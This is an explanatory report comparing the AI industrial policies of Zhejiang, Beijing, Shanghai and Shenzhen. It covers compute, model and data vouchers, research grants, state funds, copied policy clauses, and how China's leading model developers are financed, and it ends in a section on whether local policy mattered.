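# Zhejiang's AI Industrial Policy Compared with Those of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen

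## Why do Chinese local governments have AI policies of their own?

China's central government sets the general direction of AI policy and leaves most of the spending, and much of the detail, to provinces, cities and city districts. These local governments subsidise computing, give research grants and invest public money in AI companies. Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai, is of particular interest because the internet group Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek are based in its capital, Hangzhou. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen run similar programmes and try to attract many of the same companies.

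Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have different AI policies because national AI plans are loose enough to leave room for local interests. China is a unitary state, in which every government answers to the one above it, but a local government also needs revenue and has leaders who want promotion.

### Four places of unequal rank

Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments. They oversee about 300 cities, most of which include large rural areas, and the cities oversee urban districts and counties. Beijing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of provinces, so they report directly to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhejiang is an ordinary province, and its eleven cities have their own priorities. Hangzhou and Ningbo have put AI at the centre of their development plans, while Wenzhou links it to digital security and Taizhou to robotics, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang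 cities accelerate AI development with tailored strategies* (2025). For anything that a city government pays for, it is therefore often fairer to compare Beijing or Shanghai with Hangzhou than with Zhejiang as a whole.

Shenzhen is a city in Guangdong province, which has its own AI policy and aims to raise its total computing capacity by half between 2025 and 2027. Unlike Hangzhou, Shenzhen is a special economic zone, and its legislature may pass regulations for the zone that depart from national law, within limits. Zhejiang can also legislate, as it did with a regulation on promoting the digital economy, 浙江省人民代表大会常务委员会's *浙江省数字经济促进条例* (2020), but an ordinary province may not contradict national law.

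National statistics follow administrative rank, so Shenzhen's figures are hard to find in them. The table gives total spending on research and development in 2025, from the official communiqué, 国家统计局's *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026). The totals cover every field of research, and companies account for most of the spending.

| Place | Rank | R&D spending, billion yuan | Share of local GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
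| Beijing | City with provincial rank | 369.6 | 7.10% |
| Shanghai | City with provincial rank | 258.1 | 4.55% |
| Zhejiang | Province, including Hangzhou | 317.7 | 3.36% |
| Guangdong | Province, including Shenzhen | 551.0 | 3.78% |

Zhejiang outspends Shanghai here, but it also has well over twice as many people.

### Compute, vouchers and filing

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Chinese officials measure it in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, which some documents write as 1,000 P. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025) sets Shanghai a target of 200 EFLOPS for 2027, of which more than 70 per cent is to be domestic compute. Officials class domestic compute as independently controlled, which in practice means it is built on Chinese chips. A chip can do many more rough calculations in a second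 than precise ones, so two governments' figures are comparable only if both counted at the same precision.

A compute voucher is a subsidy that repays part of what a company spends on renting compute. A model voucher does the same for using another company's AI model, and a data voucher for buying training data. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission introduced all three in July 2025, in *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*. Local governments issue most vouchers, but the central government has backed the idea. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, recommended compute vouchers in its guidance for a national data-centre programme after a meeting in December 2023.

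Filing is the procedure a generative AI service must pass with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before a company may offer it to the public.

### From the State Council to the city district

The current national programme dates from August 2025, when the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, formally *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The opinions concentrate on getting AI into use in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They set targets for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, but do not define how to measure it. They also promise better computing infrastructure, support for open-source models and improvements to the filing system.

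The State Council did not specify an amount of funding or set provincial quotas in the opinions. It put the planning agency in charge of coordination and told every region to adapt the programme to local conditions. Zhang Kailin, an official at the agency, said at a news conference that month that support would come from central budget investment and from special bonds, which local governments issue to pay for projects (China Daily, 2025).

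Ministries then add instructions for their own fields. Eight central bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the planning agency and the internet regulator, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). MIIT also writes directly to its provincial counterparts, as it did for its *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025). A provincial department of economy and information technology thus takes guidance from the ministry, while the provincial government pays its staff and sets its priorities.

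Zhejiang in turn passes some of the cost of AI subsidies down to lower levels of government. In Zhejiang Province's *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2025, the provincial government encouraged localities that could afford it to subsidise companies with fast-growing research budgets. It made its own economy department, its planning commission and the governments of cities and counties jointly responsible. Three months later Wenzhou put the provincial measures into effect through its own policy, 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). Under that policy, the city's districts pay for compute vouchers, which generally cover up to 30 per cent of a contract for domestic compute and up to 10 per cent for other compute.

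Shanghai has one fewer level of government than Zhejiang. The city repays up to 30 per cent of a company's compute rent, and the city and its districts together may repay up to the full rent for a year, with preference for small, young companies. Companies can also combine subsidies from different levels of government. Officials of Beijing's "sub-centre", a new administrative district in the east of the city, proposed their own compute voucher in a draft policy, 北京市人民政府's *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, and promised to recommend companies for the city and national vouchers as well. Hangzhou tops up certain national and provincial research grants by a quarter, under 杭州市人民政府办公厅's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024). Inside Shenzhen, the Qianhai development zone also has AI incentives, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A headline figure from one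 level of government may therefore leave out much of the support a company could receive, or include promises that another government has to fund.

Local governments sometimes make policy before the central government does. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* came out well before the State Council published its opinions in August 2025, and Hangzhou, Zhejiang and Shanghai had also acted by then. They had a signal from the premier, who announced an "AI+" initiative in March 2024, but they worked out subsidies and targets first, and the State Council later asked for the best local practices to be spread more widely. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that Hangzhou and Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, also had AI policies before the national plan of 2017.

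### What local officials gain, and what they control

Tax revenue is the most obvious motive. Local governments keep half of the value-added tax and 40 per cent of the corporate income tax that companies pay, so when a company moves from Hangzhou to Shanghai, Hangzhou loses that revenue. Provinces and cities also announce growth targets each year, and a fast-growing industry helps their leaders meet them.

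Career incentives are a less certain explanation. Higher Party bodies appoint and promote local leaders. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh draw on earlier research to describe a system of centralised politics and decentralised economics, in which local leaders have some freedom in how they develop the local economy and the central leadership monitors how well they carry out its mandates. They did not test whether success in AI helps local leaders win promotion, but they do use careers to explain why Beijing, the country's leading AI centre, took nearly six years to respond to the national plan of 2017 with a long-term plan of its own. They speculate, plausibly, that Cai Qi, the city's Party secretary from 2017 to 2022, was so close to Xi Jinping that he had little need to prove his loyalty with a quick response.

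The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, compares the vouchers with earlier policy on steel, solar panels, batteries and electric cars, in which the central government named a priority and local governments competed to subsidise "local champions".

Local governments can afford to compete because most public spending passes through them. They spent 24.4 trillion yuan from their general budgets in 2025, against 4.3 trillion by the central government, according to finance ministry figures reported by 刘 in *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*. Part of the local money comes from central transfers, so the split overstates their independence. The local share of public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016, according to Nesta, and to 66.8 per cent in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures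 on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025). In 2025 it slipped to 66.1 per cent, or 871 billion yuan, because central spending grew by 6.7 per cent and local spending by 3.3 per cent. None of these figures separates AI from the rest of science.

City governments can offer companies more than money. They allocate urban land, which the state owns, and can give a company a site or cheap offices. They own investment companies that buy stakes in start-ups. Their agencies also hold health, transport and business records, which AI developers may want for training or testing their products.

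### How far local plans follow the central one

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh made the most systematic comparison of central and local AI policy. They measured local policy against the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in which the State Council made AI a national priority in July 2017. They searched two Chinese databases and some provincial websites for documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title, and collected 580 that provincial-level governments issued between 2017 and 2022. They compared the goals and wording of the national plan with those of the provincial plans that cited it. They also ranked the provinces by how quickly they responded, how many policies they issued and how many types of policy tool they used. They then looked for combinations of local conditions, such as strong companies or political influence, that went with a high rank.

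By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provinces had formally complied by issuing a long-term AI plan that cited the national one. Zhejiang took 136 days to produce its plan, Guangdong 368, Shanghai 412 and Beijing 2,123. But speed is a poor measure of commitment. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some quick provinces more or less copied the central text, while richer ones took time to adapt it. Zhejiang was rich and quick, so it does not fit that explanation well. Shanghai was slower but issued 31 AI policies, more than any other province.

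The central and provincial governments gave quite different reasons for wanting AI. The State Council's plan referred to international competition or national competitiveness 14 times, to national security 8 times and to defence 11 times. All the provincial plans together referred to these subjects 11, 4 and 14 times, and those of Beijing and Shanghai never did. Most of the provincial references to defence came from places with large military industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan. When Anhui's government wrote about competition, it meant competition with other Chinese provinces, some of which already had AI plans. The State Council also wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, while the provinces wrote mainly about services, applications and companies.

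Provincial governments were also more ambitious than the State Council about industrial output. For 2020 the council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan, while the provincial targets added up to 432 billion. Nesta had reached a similar total, 429 billion, but warned that the line between core AI and related industries is fuzzy. The 432 billion is also uncertain because Khanal and colleagues had to work backwards from targets for later years to get 2020 figures for Beijing, Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei, and because Shanghai's 100 billion was for an "important AI industry", a separate category. Without these five places the total is 142 billion, so eight provinces, not including most of the leading AI centres, had still promised nearly the whole national target.

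It is less certain that the provinces cared little about security. A provincial government has no foreign policy and does not command the army, so it may have left both out of its plans more because they are the central government's job than because it disagreed about their importance. Plans also only announce what a government intends, and do not record whether it spent the money, whether companies would have invested anyway or whether the output appeared. Khanal and colleagues placed Beijing alone at the top for global ambition and Shanghai and Guangdong next, with Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, in a third group that hoped to lead only in particular fields. Their study covers only provincial-level policies, so it leaves out those that Hangzhou and Shenzhen wrote for themselves.

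Local governments have continued to set more ambitious targets than the central government since the 2017 plan. In December 2025 Chongqing, another city with provincial rank, published its response to the "AI Plus" opinions, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). The city promised to pass the national target of 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents in 2026, a year early, and to exceed 80 per cent by 2027.

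## What does each government offer AI companies?

Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen offer AI companies nearly the same package: vouchers for compute, models and data, research grants, and public investment funds. The amounts and eligibility rules differ a good deal.

A voucher refunds a share of a company's bill, up to a cap. At a rate of 30 per cent, a company reaches a cap of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) when its bill is 1.67 million yuan, and a cap of 8 million yuan when its bill is 26.7 million yuan. Two governments with the same headline rate may therefore be targeting companies that spend quite different amounts. The rates are also maximums, and officials can pay less.

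### Compute

The Zhejiang Provincial People's Government leaves compute vouchers to the cities and counties that can afford them. Its 27 measures, in force from 31 May 2025 to the end of 2027, only limit what they may pay to 30 per cent of a contract for domestic compute and 10 per cent for other compute, with a ceiling of 8 million yuan. Hangzhou's 2024 measures, which also run to the end of 2027, are more generous. The city budgets 250 million yuan a year and pays up to 20 per cent on other compute, twice the provincial limit. It caps support at 8 million yuan a company but can relax the cap for developers of multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text).

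In June 2025 Hangzhou announced 1 billion yuan of compute vouchers over four years, according to *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025) on the city's website. The existing budget of 250 million yuan a year would total the same amount over four years, so the announcement probably repackaged it. The city also promised combined subsidies of 60 per cent, more than its own voucher can provide. Wenzhou uses the provincial rates but caps support at 500,000 yuan a year for each recipient.

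Some of the smallest companies in Zhejiang get the highest subsidy rate. Since March 2026 Binjiang, a high-tech district of Hangzhou, has covered 60 per cent of the compute costs of "one-person companies", whose founders use AI in place of a staff. They receive the subsidy without applying, as credit in their Alibaba Cloud accounts, so it also brings business to another Hangzhou company. Meng, Xiao and Tu (2026), in *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵*, interviewed two recipients for the Hangzhou Daily. One is a video start-up that moved from Shanghai in August. Compute accounts for nearly 90 per cent of its operating costs. It has a core team of eight, so small teams evidently qualify too. The other company received its first credit, a little over 20,000 yuan, in October.

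Shanghai's economy and information technology commission put 600 million yuan into compute vouchers in July 2025, offering them at a rate of 30 per cent with no cap per company. Qualifying companies in planned "AI towns" can also receive 1 million yuan of each kind of voucher (compute, model and data), at rates of up to 100 per cent. The commission gave no yearly budget or end date, but a year later Shanghai was still promising to continue the vouchers for small and medium-sized companies, according to China Daily's *New initiative helps SMEs better leverage AI agents* (2026).

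Shenzhen pays a higher basic rate and is stricter about how companies use the compute. Its training voucher covers up to 50 per cent of a contract, or 60 per cent for a company less than a year old, to a maximum of 10 million yuan a year. Under the city's application guide of October 2025, the yearly bill must be at least 500,000 yuan, and the company must be training a large model or testing one during training. A company that only runs a finished model for its customers does not qualify. The company deducts the voucher from its bill, and the supplier claims the money from the city. The city's rules require suppliers to operate in Shenzhen and have at least 300 P (0.3 EFLOPS) of compute at half precision.

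These terms rest on measures from December 2024, which provided 500 million yuan for renting compute. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) still cites them and keeps the same rates. The superseded *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) favoured smaller companies, with a cap of 3 million yuan for small and medium-sized ones and 2 million for larger ones. Shenzhen's Longgang district has its own subsidy of 30 per cent, up to 6 million yuan, under *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施*, in force for three years from January 2025.

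Beijing's city government has changed which AI companies it helps. In 2025, under the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025), it repaid up to 20 per cent of a company's compute rent. The subsidy was capped at 30 million yuan, which only a bill of at least 150 million yuan would have reached. To apply, developers of large models needed a compute bill of at least 80 million yuan, and developers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) needed one of at least 20 million.

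For 2026 the bureau divided applicants into four groups:

- Research institutes of a new type that the city recognises can recover up to 50 per cent, to a maximum of 30 million yuan.
- Companies with approved AI projects and compute contracts of at least 20 million yuan can recover 20 per cent, up to 5 million.
- Open-source projects can recover 20 per cent, up to 1 million.
- Newly filed models and agents qualify for 10 per cent, up to 300,000.

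The most an ordinary company can claim thus fell from 30 million yuan to 5 million. The bureau's guides give no overall budget, but CGTN (2026) reported that a city official put Beijing's compute subsidies since 2023 at more than 7 billion yuan.

Beijing sets these terms in yearly application guides, while its AI plans mainly set targets. The plans for 2023–2025 and 2024–2025 have expired. Their successor, published in January 2026, contains nine action programmes, according to Wang (2026). In July 2026 the city added measures on AI agents. The Beijing Municipal Government's official summary of the measures, *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), lists four priorities (technology, applications, industry and ecosystem) but no rates or sums. According to the financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026), the measures call for more support through compute vouchers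 and encourage local experiments with vouchers for agents and for tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use.

Beijing's districts have simpler terms. The development zone known as E-Town repays 30 per cent, up to 20 million yuan a year, under its *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*. The sub-centre's draft policy of October 2025 proposed 30 per cent, up to 500,000 yuan.

The table covers compute vouchers only, with amounts in yuan.

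| Issued by | Highest rate | Cap | Budget | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhejiang province (limits for local governments) | 30% domestic, 10% other | 8 million | Left to local governments | 31 May 2025 to end of 2027 |
| Hangzhou | 30% domestic, 20% other | 8 million a year | 250 million a year | 19 August 2024 to end of 2027 |
| Wenzhou | 30% domestic, 10% other | 500,000 a year | Left to districts, with city support | 1 October 2025 to end of 2027 |
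| Shanghai | 30%; up to 100% for one year with districts | None stated | 600 million | 28 July 2025, no end date stated |
| Shenzhen | 50%; 60% for companies under a year old | 10 million a year | 500 million | December 2024, still applied in 2026 |
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | 30% | 6 million | Limited, no figure stated | 10 January 2025, for three years |
| Beijing | 10% to 50%, depending on the applicant | 300,000 to 30 million | None stated | 2026 round, for compute used up to 31 March 2026 |
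| E-Town, Beijing | 30% | 20 million a year | 100 million a year | 2024 policy, applied in 2026 |
| Beijing sub-centre (draft) | 30% | 500,000 a year | None stated | October 2025 |

Suppose a company spends 1 million yuan a year on compute. Shanghai, Longgang, Hangzhou and Wenzhou would each repay up to 300,000 yuan, though Hangzhou and Wenzhou cover only domestic compute. The Beijing sub-centre would also repay up to 300,000 yuan if it adopted its draft policy. Shenzhen's city government would repay up to 500,000 yuan, or 600,000 for a company in its first year. In Beijing, the company would receive 100,000 yuan for a newly filed model and 200,000 for an open-source project.

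On a bill of 10 million yuan, Shanghai, Longgang and Hangzhou would repay up to 3 million and Shenzhen up to 5 million. Wenzhou and the sub-centre's draft cap repayment at 500,000. A developer training a large model might spend 100 million yuan. Shanghai's 30 per cent rate would then come to 30 million on paper, compared with 10 million in Shenzhen and 8 million in Hangzhou. A company with an approved project in Beijing would get 5 million, a quarter of what the 2025 terms allowed for the same spending.

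Shanghai and its districts could together cover a company's entire compute bill for a year, whether it is 1 million yuan or 10 million. The city is unlikely to intend this for many large users, because 60 companies with bills of 10 million yuan would use up the 600 million if the districts did not contribute. Beijing limits combined support from all levels of government to half of a contract's compute cost. Shenzhen rejects projects for which other public money already exceeds half of the contract. Hangzhou's budget would also limit support, covering 31 companies a year at the full 8 million yuan each.

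### Domestic chips

Of these governments, only Zhejiang and its cities pay a higher voucher rate for domestic compute. In Wenzhou, a company with a bill of 1 million yuan gets 300,000 yuan if it rents domestic compute and 100,000 if it does not. But the vouchers are capped, so they give companies with the largest bills the least incentive to choose Chinese chips. Wenzhou pays 500,000 yuan on any bill of 5 million or more, whichever chips the company uses, and in Hangzhou the difference disappears at 40 million yuan unless the city relaxes its cap.

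Shanghai subsidises all rented compute at the same rate and supports domestic chips by paying up to 10 per cent of the cost of building domestic facilities, which fits the target for domestic compute in its March 2025 plan. Beijing does not subsidise equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. It names no manufacturers, so a new warning from the central government could change which chips qualify even if the city's rules stay the same. Shenzhen's application guide does not distinguish between chips.

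Zhejiang also tries to limit the building of computing facilities. The province bars local governments and state-owned companies, in principle, from investing in small ones, and encourages large companies to rent out compute through public clouds instead. This suits Alibaba, which already runs one of China's largest clouds from Hangzhou.

### Models and data

Model vouchers go to companies that apply AI, so they help developers only by bringing them customers. Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan for them, half of what it set aside for compute, and repays up to 50 per cent of a contract, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. Beijing's E-Town offers the same rate and cap under its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*, with a budget of 100 million yuan a year. E-Town pays only for models that have passed the filing procedure, and excludes hardware and labour. In July 2026 it also opened a platform that takes up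 to 65 per cent off the price of a model at purchase, so that small companies do not have to pay first and wait for a refund.

Zhejiang allows its local governments to pay up to 30 per cent of the cost of models, to a limit of 5 million yuan, but Wenzhou again sets its limit at 500,000. Longgang pays 30 per cent up to 2 million, and the sub-centre's draft offers the same rate up to 300,000. Any of these subsidies might help a hospital or factory that wants to try an AI product. For a bank with a contract worth 10 million yuan, Shanghai's 5 million would be a substantial contribution, but Wenzhou's 500,000 would cover only 5 per cent.

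Data vouchers are smaller. Shanghai budgeted 100 million yuan and repays up to 30 per cent of a purchase, capped at 5 million. Zhejiang sets the same rate with a limit of 2 million, Longgang pays 20 per cent up to 1 million, and the sub-centre proposed 10 per cent up to 1 million. Shanghai, Longgang and the sub-centre require buyer and seller to be unrelated, which should stop companies from collecting subsidies by selling data to their own affiliates. Shanghai's voucher lowers developers' costs wherever the data come from, but Wenzhou's rewards local supply. Each Wenzhou district picks up to five good datasets a year that local organisations have built or used and listed on the city's data exchange, and repays up to 30 per cent of the investment.

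### Research grants and funds

Shanghai and Hangzhou offer the largest research grants for a single project, with a maximum of 50 million yuan in both cities. Shanghai pays up to 30 per cent of the cost of AI research in priority fields and up to 70 per cent for projects that use AI in science. It aims to support at least 100 such projects within two years. A new research institute in Shanghai under a leading scientist can receive up to 500 million yuan over three to five years. Hangzhou's 2025 plan offered its grants for core technologies and models.

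Zhejiang's provincial grant is smaller, at up to 10 million yuan a project. The limit rises to 30 million for major projects led by a consortium, with the province, city and county sharing the cost. The province's general economic policy for 2025 set the same 10 million maximum for a programme of more than 400 major science and technology projects, according to the technology news site Laoyaoba, so the limit is not specific to AI. Zhejiang is more unusual in how it chooses people to support. Someone with a salary above 1 million yuan and more than five years in research and development can qualify directly as a "leading talent", and the province also counts contributions to open-source software and experience of training models on thousands of chips. Engineers who have spent their careers in companies should find these criteria easier to meet than a test based on papers and degrees.

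Beijing's industrial plan of May 2025 offered up to 50 million yuan for pilot platforms and production lines for products such as AI glasses and robots, according to Yuanli Society's *Beijing* (2025). Shenzhen's city and district governments intended to raise 4.5 billion yuan in 2025 for vouchers and other AI support, according to Huanqiu's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券* (2025). Shenzhen's figure is several times Shanghai's 1 billion yuan for all three vouchers, but it covers more kinds of subsidy and two levels of government.

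Investment funds are even harder to compare, because a fund's announced size can include private money that the government hopes to attract. Zhejiang planned a group of AI funds worth more than 10 billion yuan, while Hangzhou, its capital, aimed for 100 billion by the end of 2025. A city is unlikely to have ten times as much money for AI as its province, so the two governments were probably counting different things. Shanghai's July 2025 measures mention a city fund that invests through other funds, but don't give its size.

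Revenue targets raise the same difficulty. Zhejiang wants 1 trillion yuan of core AI industry revenue by 2027, counting only companies above an official size threshold, and 1.2 trillion by 2030. Beijing's January 2026 plan targets a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan within two years. Hangzhou's target for 2025 alone was more than 390 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025).

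### Borrowed clauses

Parts of these policies are nearly identical. Shanghai defined its model voucher as help for organisations that use another company's model in a particular field, either through a cloud platform or on their own systems. Wenzhou published almost the same definition a month later, and the Beijing sub-centre's draft repeated it in October 2025. The draft and Shanghai's policy also both offer 5 per cent of the value of AI device sales or rentals, up to 5 million yuan, and give the same list of service platforms to support. Shanghai pays up to 20 million yuan for a platform, while the draft offers 500,000. The economy bureau of Tongzhou district, which wrote the draft, seems to have kept Shanghai's wording and changed the sum to one it could afford.

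Officials in the sub-centre say openly that they draw on other governments' policies. When drafting a policy on AI in tourism, they studied those of Shanghai, Shenzhen and other places, according to their drafting note. The Beijing Municipal Government's *《关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施》起草说明* says that they set the amounts in a policy on one-person companies by reference to the sub-centre's existing policies and the standards of "advanced" regions. This practice may be why so many places use a 30 per cent rate for compute. A recommendation from the central government could explain why the governments all chose vouchers, but not why their policies contain the same sentences.

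Zhejiang's provincial government seems to have taken parts of its policy from Hangzhou, the provincial capital. Its clause on financing computing centres closely follows Hangzhou's from 2024. Both cover loans secured on servers and help with interest of up to 10 million yuan a year for each company, then list the same two financial instruments in the same order. Zhejiang's voucher ceiling of 8 million yuan is also the same as Hangzhou's.

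Support for one-person companies spread in the same way in 2026. In January, Shenzhen began a two-year plan that aims for more than ten dedicated communities by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). Binjiang followed in March, and the Beijing sub-centre followed in April with the second draft of its policy, the Beijing Municipal Government's *关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*. In August, E-Town included one-person companies in its "token economy" package and said it hoped to attract more than 5,000 of them, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town unveils city's first token economy policy package* (2026). Not all of this money was new. E-Town's package included 100 million yuan a year of compute vouchers, the same amount as in its 2024 policy, and the sub-centre's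 second draft offered one-person companies the same rates and caps for compute and models that its first draft had proposed for companies in general.

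## Has local competition helped China build frontier models?

Local governments have helped many small AI companies, but there is little evidence that competition between these governments produced China's strongest models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the leading developers in Zhejiang, paid for their models mainly with private money. Some developers in Beijing and Shanghai relied more on public investors.

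### Compute and revenue

Zhejiang had 197 EFLOPS of compute at the end of September 2026, according to Zhejiang Daily's *浙江深化“数字浙江”建设* (2026). In October, a Shanghai official said the city had more than 200 EFLOPS of AI compute, according to 东方财富网's *上海累计超过200款大模型完成备案* (2026). If Shanghai counted compute the same way as in its 2025 plan, it reached its 2027 target more than a year early.

Beijing's total is lower and less certain. In July the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences put it at more than 60 EFLOPS, according to 证券时报's *《北京数字经济发展报告（2025—2026）》发布 2025年人工智能核心产业规模约4500亿元*, but that figure was probably several months old. The city's economy bureau hoped to add 50 EFLOPS in the second half of the year and finish the year above 130, according to 中财网's *北京力争下半年新增智能算力5万P 国产算力产业链有望迎高成长机遇* (2026). Those targets imply a total of about 80 EFLOPS by the middle of the year.

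No comparable total is available for Shenzhen. Its Futian district has a target of 80 EFLOPS for the five-year plan that ends in 2030, according to 财联社's *国资下场，“十五五”剑指80000P，深圳福田算力跑出“加速度”* (2026), but this is one district's target, not the city's existing capacity.

Even the three available totals, for Zhejiang, Shanghai and Beijing, are a poor basis for a ranking because they came without a number format. MIIT's national figure for June, 2,185 EFLOPS, was for calculations with 16-bit numbers (周 and 唐, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*). A government that counted with 8-bit numbers instead could double its total.

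Governments also count different kinds of compute. Shanghai's figure is for AI compute, while Zhejiang's 197 EFLOPS covers all compute. Tide News's *数字经济挑大梁 人工智能锻筋骨* (2026) put Zhejiang's AI compute at about 187 EFLOPS.

A local total for computing capacity also doesn't show how much the government has built or who uses it. Zhejiang's total covers 113 computing centres (黄, 2026, *浙江算力规模超198EFLOPS，智算占比96%，AI正走进乡村、医院和路口|一线*). It may include Alibaba's cloud and centres belonging to the state telecom companies. Beijing relies on data centres outside its borders. The data-centre company Runze runs twelve in Langfang, in neighbouring Hebei province, and its president said they serve the whole region around Beijing (Beijing Daily, 2026, *北京要把算力中心“搬上天”*). Runze also has a large cluster in Pinghu, a Zhejiang city bordering Shanghai.

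Core AI industry revenue is no better a measure. Zhejiang reported 582.9 billion yuan for January to August 2026. Beijing's academy put the "scale" of the city's core AI industry at about 450 billion yuan for 2025. Fan's *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* reports that Shanghai expected AI "output" of more than 550 billion yuan, apparently also for 2025. These figures cover different periods and lists of companies, and "scale" and "output" may not mean revenue.

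Definitions differ even within Zhejiang. An official there put the revenue of the province's "AI industry cluster" at 187.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, or about 31 billion a month, compared with 73 billion a month for the core AI industry.

### Money paid

Zhejiang Daily reported that 54 organisations in the province had won 408 million yuan in national compute vouchers, or 37 per cent of the total, which implies about 1.1 billion yuan nationwide. The central government funds the vouchers, so Zhejiang's share reflects the success of its applicants more than the generosity of its government.

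Hangzhou's Xihu district is one of the few local governments that publish how much they have paid out in their own vouchers. It has paid 16.6 million yuan in compute subsidies since 2024, in 75 awards to smaller companies, according to Hangzhou Daily's *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌* (2026). The average award was about 220,000 yuan. One of the larger awards, 1.47 million yuan in 2025, went to a company with an AI weather model. The district has also paid 26.85 million yuan in compute vouchers for open-source communities. Its AI subsidies of all kinds came to more than 300 million yuan this year.

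Beijing's city AI fund works on a larger scale. By the end of April 2026 it had approved 6.46 billion yuan for 64 projects and paid out 4.61 billion, according to Beijing Daily's *产业规模再创新高，AI“第一城”群星闪耀* (2026). Unlike with a voucher, the city gets a stake that it may later sell at a profit.

*云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reported that Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026, down from 67.8 billion in the previous quarter. At the September quarter's rate, Alibaba takes two days to spend the value of all the national vouchers, a little over eight days to spend as much as Beijing's fund has paid out in total, and less than two weeks to match the 7 billion yuan that Beijing has put into compute subsidies since 2023.

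Much of this spending pays for cloud services that Alibaba sells to others, so it overstates the cost of the company's own models. The part of the business that includes its model laboratory and Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, which is still more than twice what Beijing's fund has paid out.

### Who builds the models, and who pays

China's leading developers have their headquarters in the same four places. The table lists the best known.

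| Developer | Base | Main sources of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Its founder's hedge fund until 2026, then technology companies and state-backed investors |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Hangzhou | Its own revenue and the sale of shares |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Beijing | Private investors, including Alibaba |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Beijing | Private investors and state funds, including Beijing's and Hangzhou's; Hong Kong listing in January 2026 |
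| ByteDance (Doubao) | Beijing | Its own revenue |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Private investors; Hong Kong listing in January 2026 |
| StepFun | Shanghai | Private investors and Shanghai state capital |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Shenzhen | Its own revenue |
| Huawei (Pangu) | Shenzhen | Its own revenue |

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, well over a year after it became famous. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). All of Beijing's AI companies together raised less in 2025, when the city counted 243 deals worth 28 billion yuan. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in enough of the money himself to keep control, and that Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside backers.

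State investors joined DeepSeek's second funding round later in 2026, which raised nearly $16 billion more, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Company records list China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026). Both companies belong to the central government, so their investments are not evidence of local support.

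### The case that local policy mattered

A developer gains from having engineers, suppliers and customers nearby, and a local government can help bring them together. Infinigence AI, which Fan calls a chip start-up, had seven employees when it moved into the Foundation Model Innovation Center, a government-backed cluster in Shanghai. Two years later it had more than 200 and had raised nearly 500 million yuan in a single funding round. Its chief executive, Xia Lixue, gave more credit to being close to compute, suppliers and engineers than to individual subsidies.

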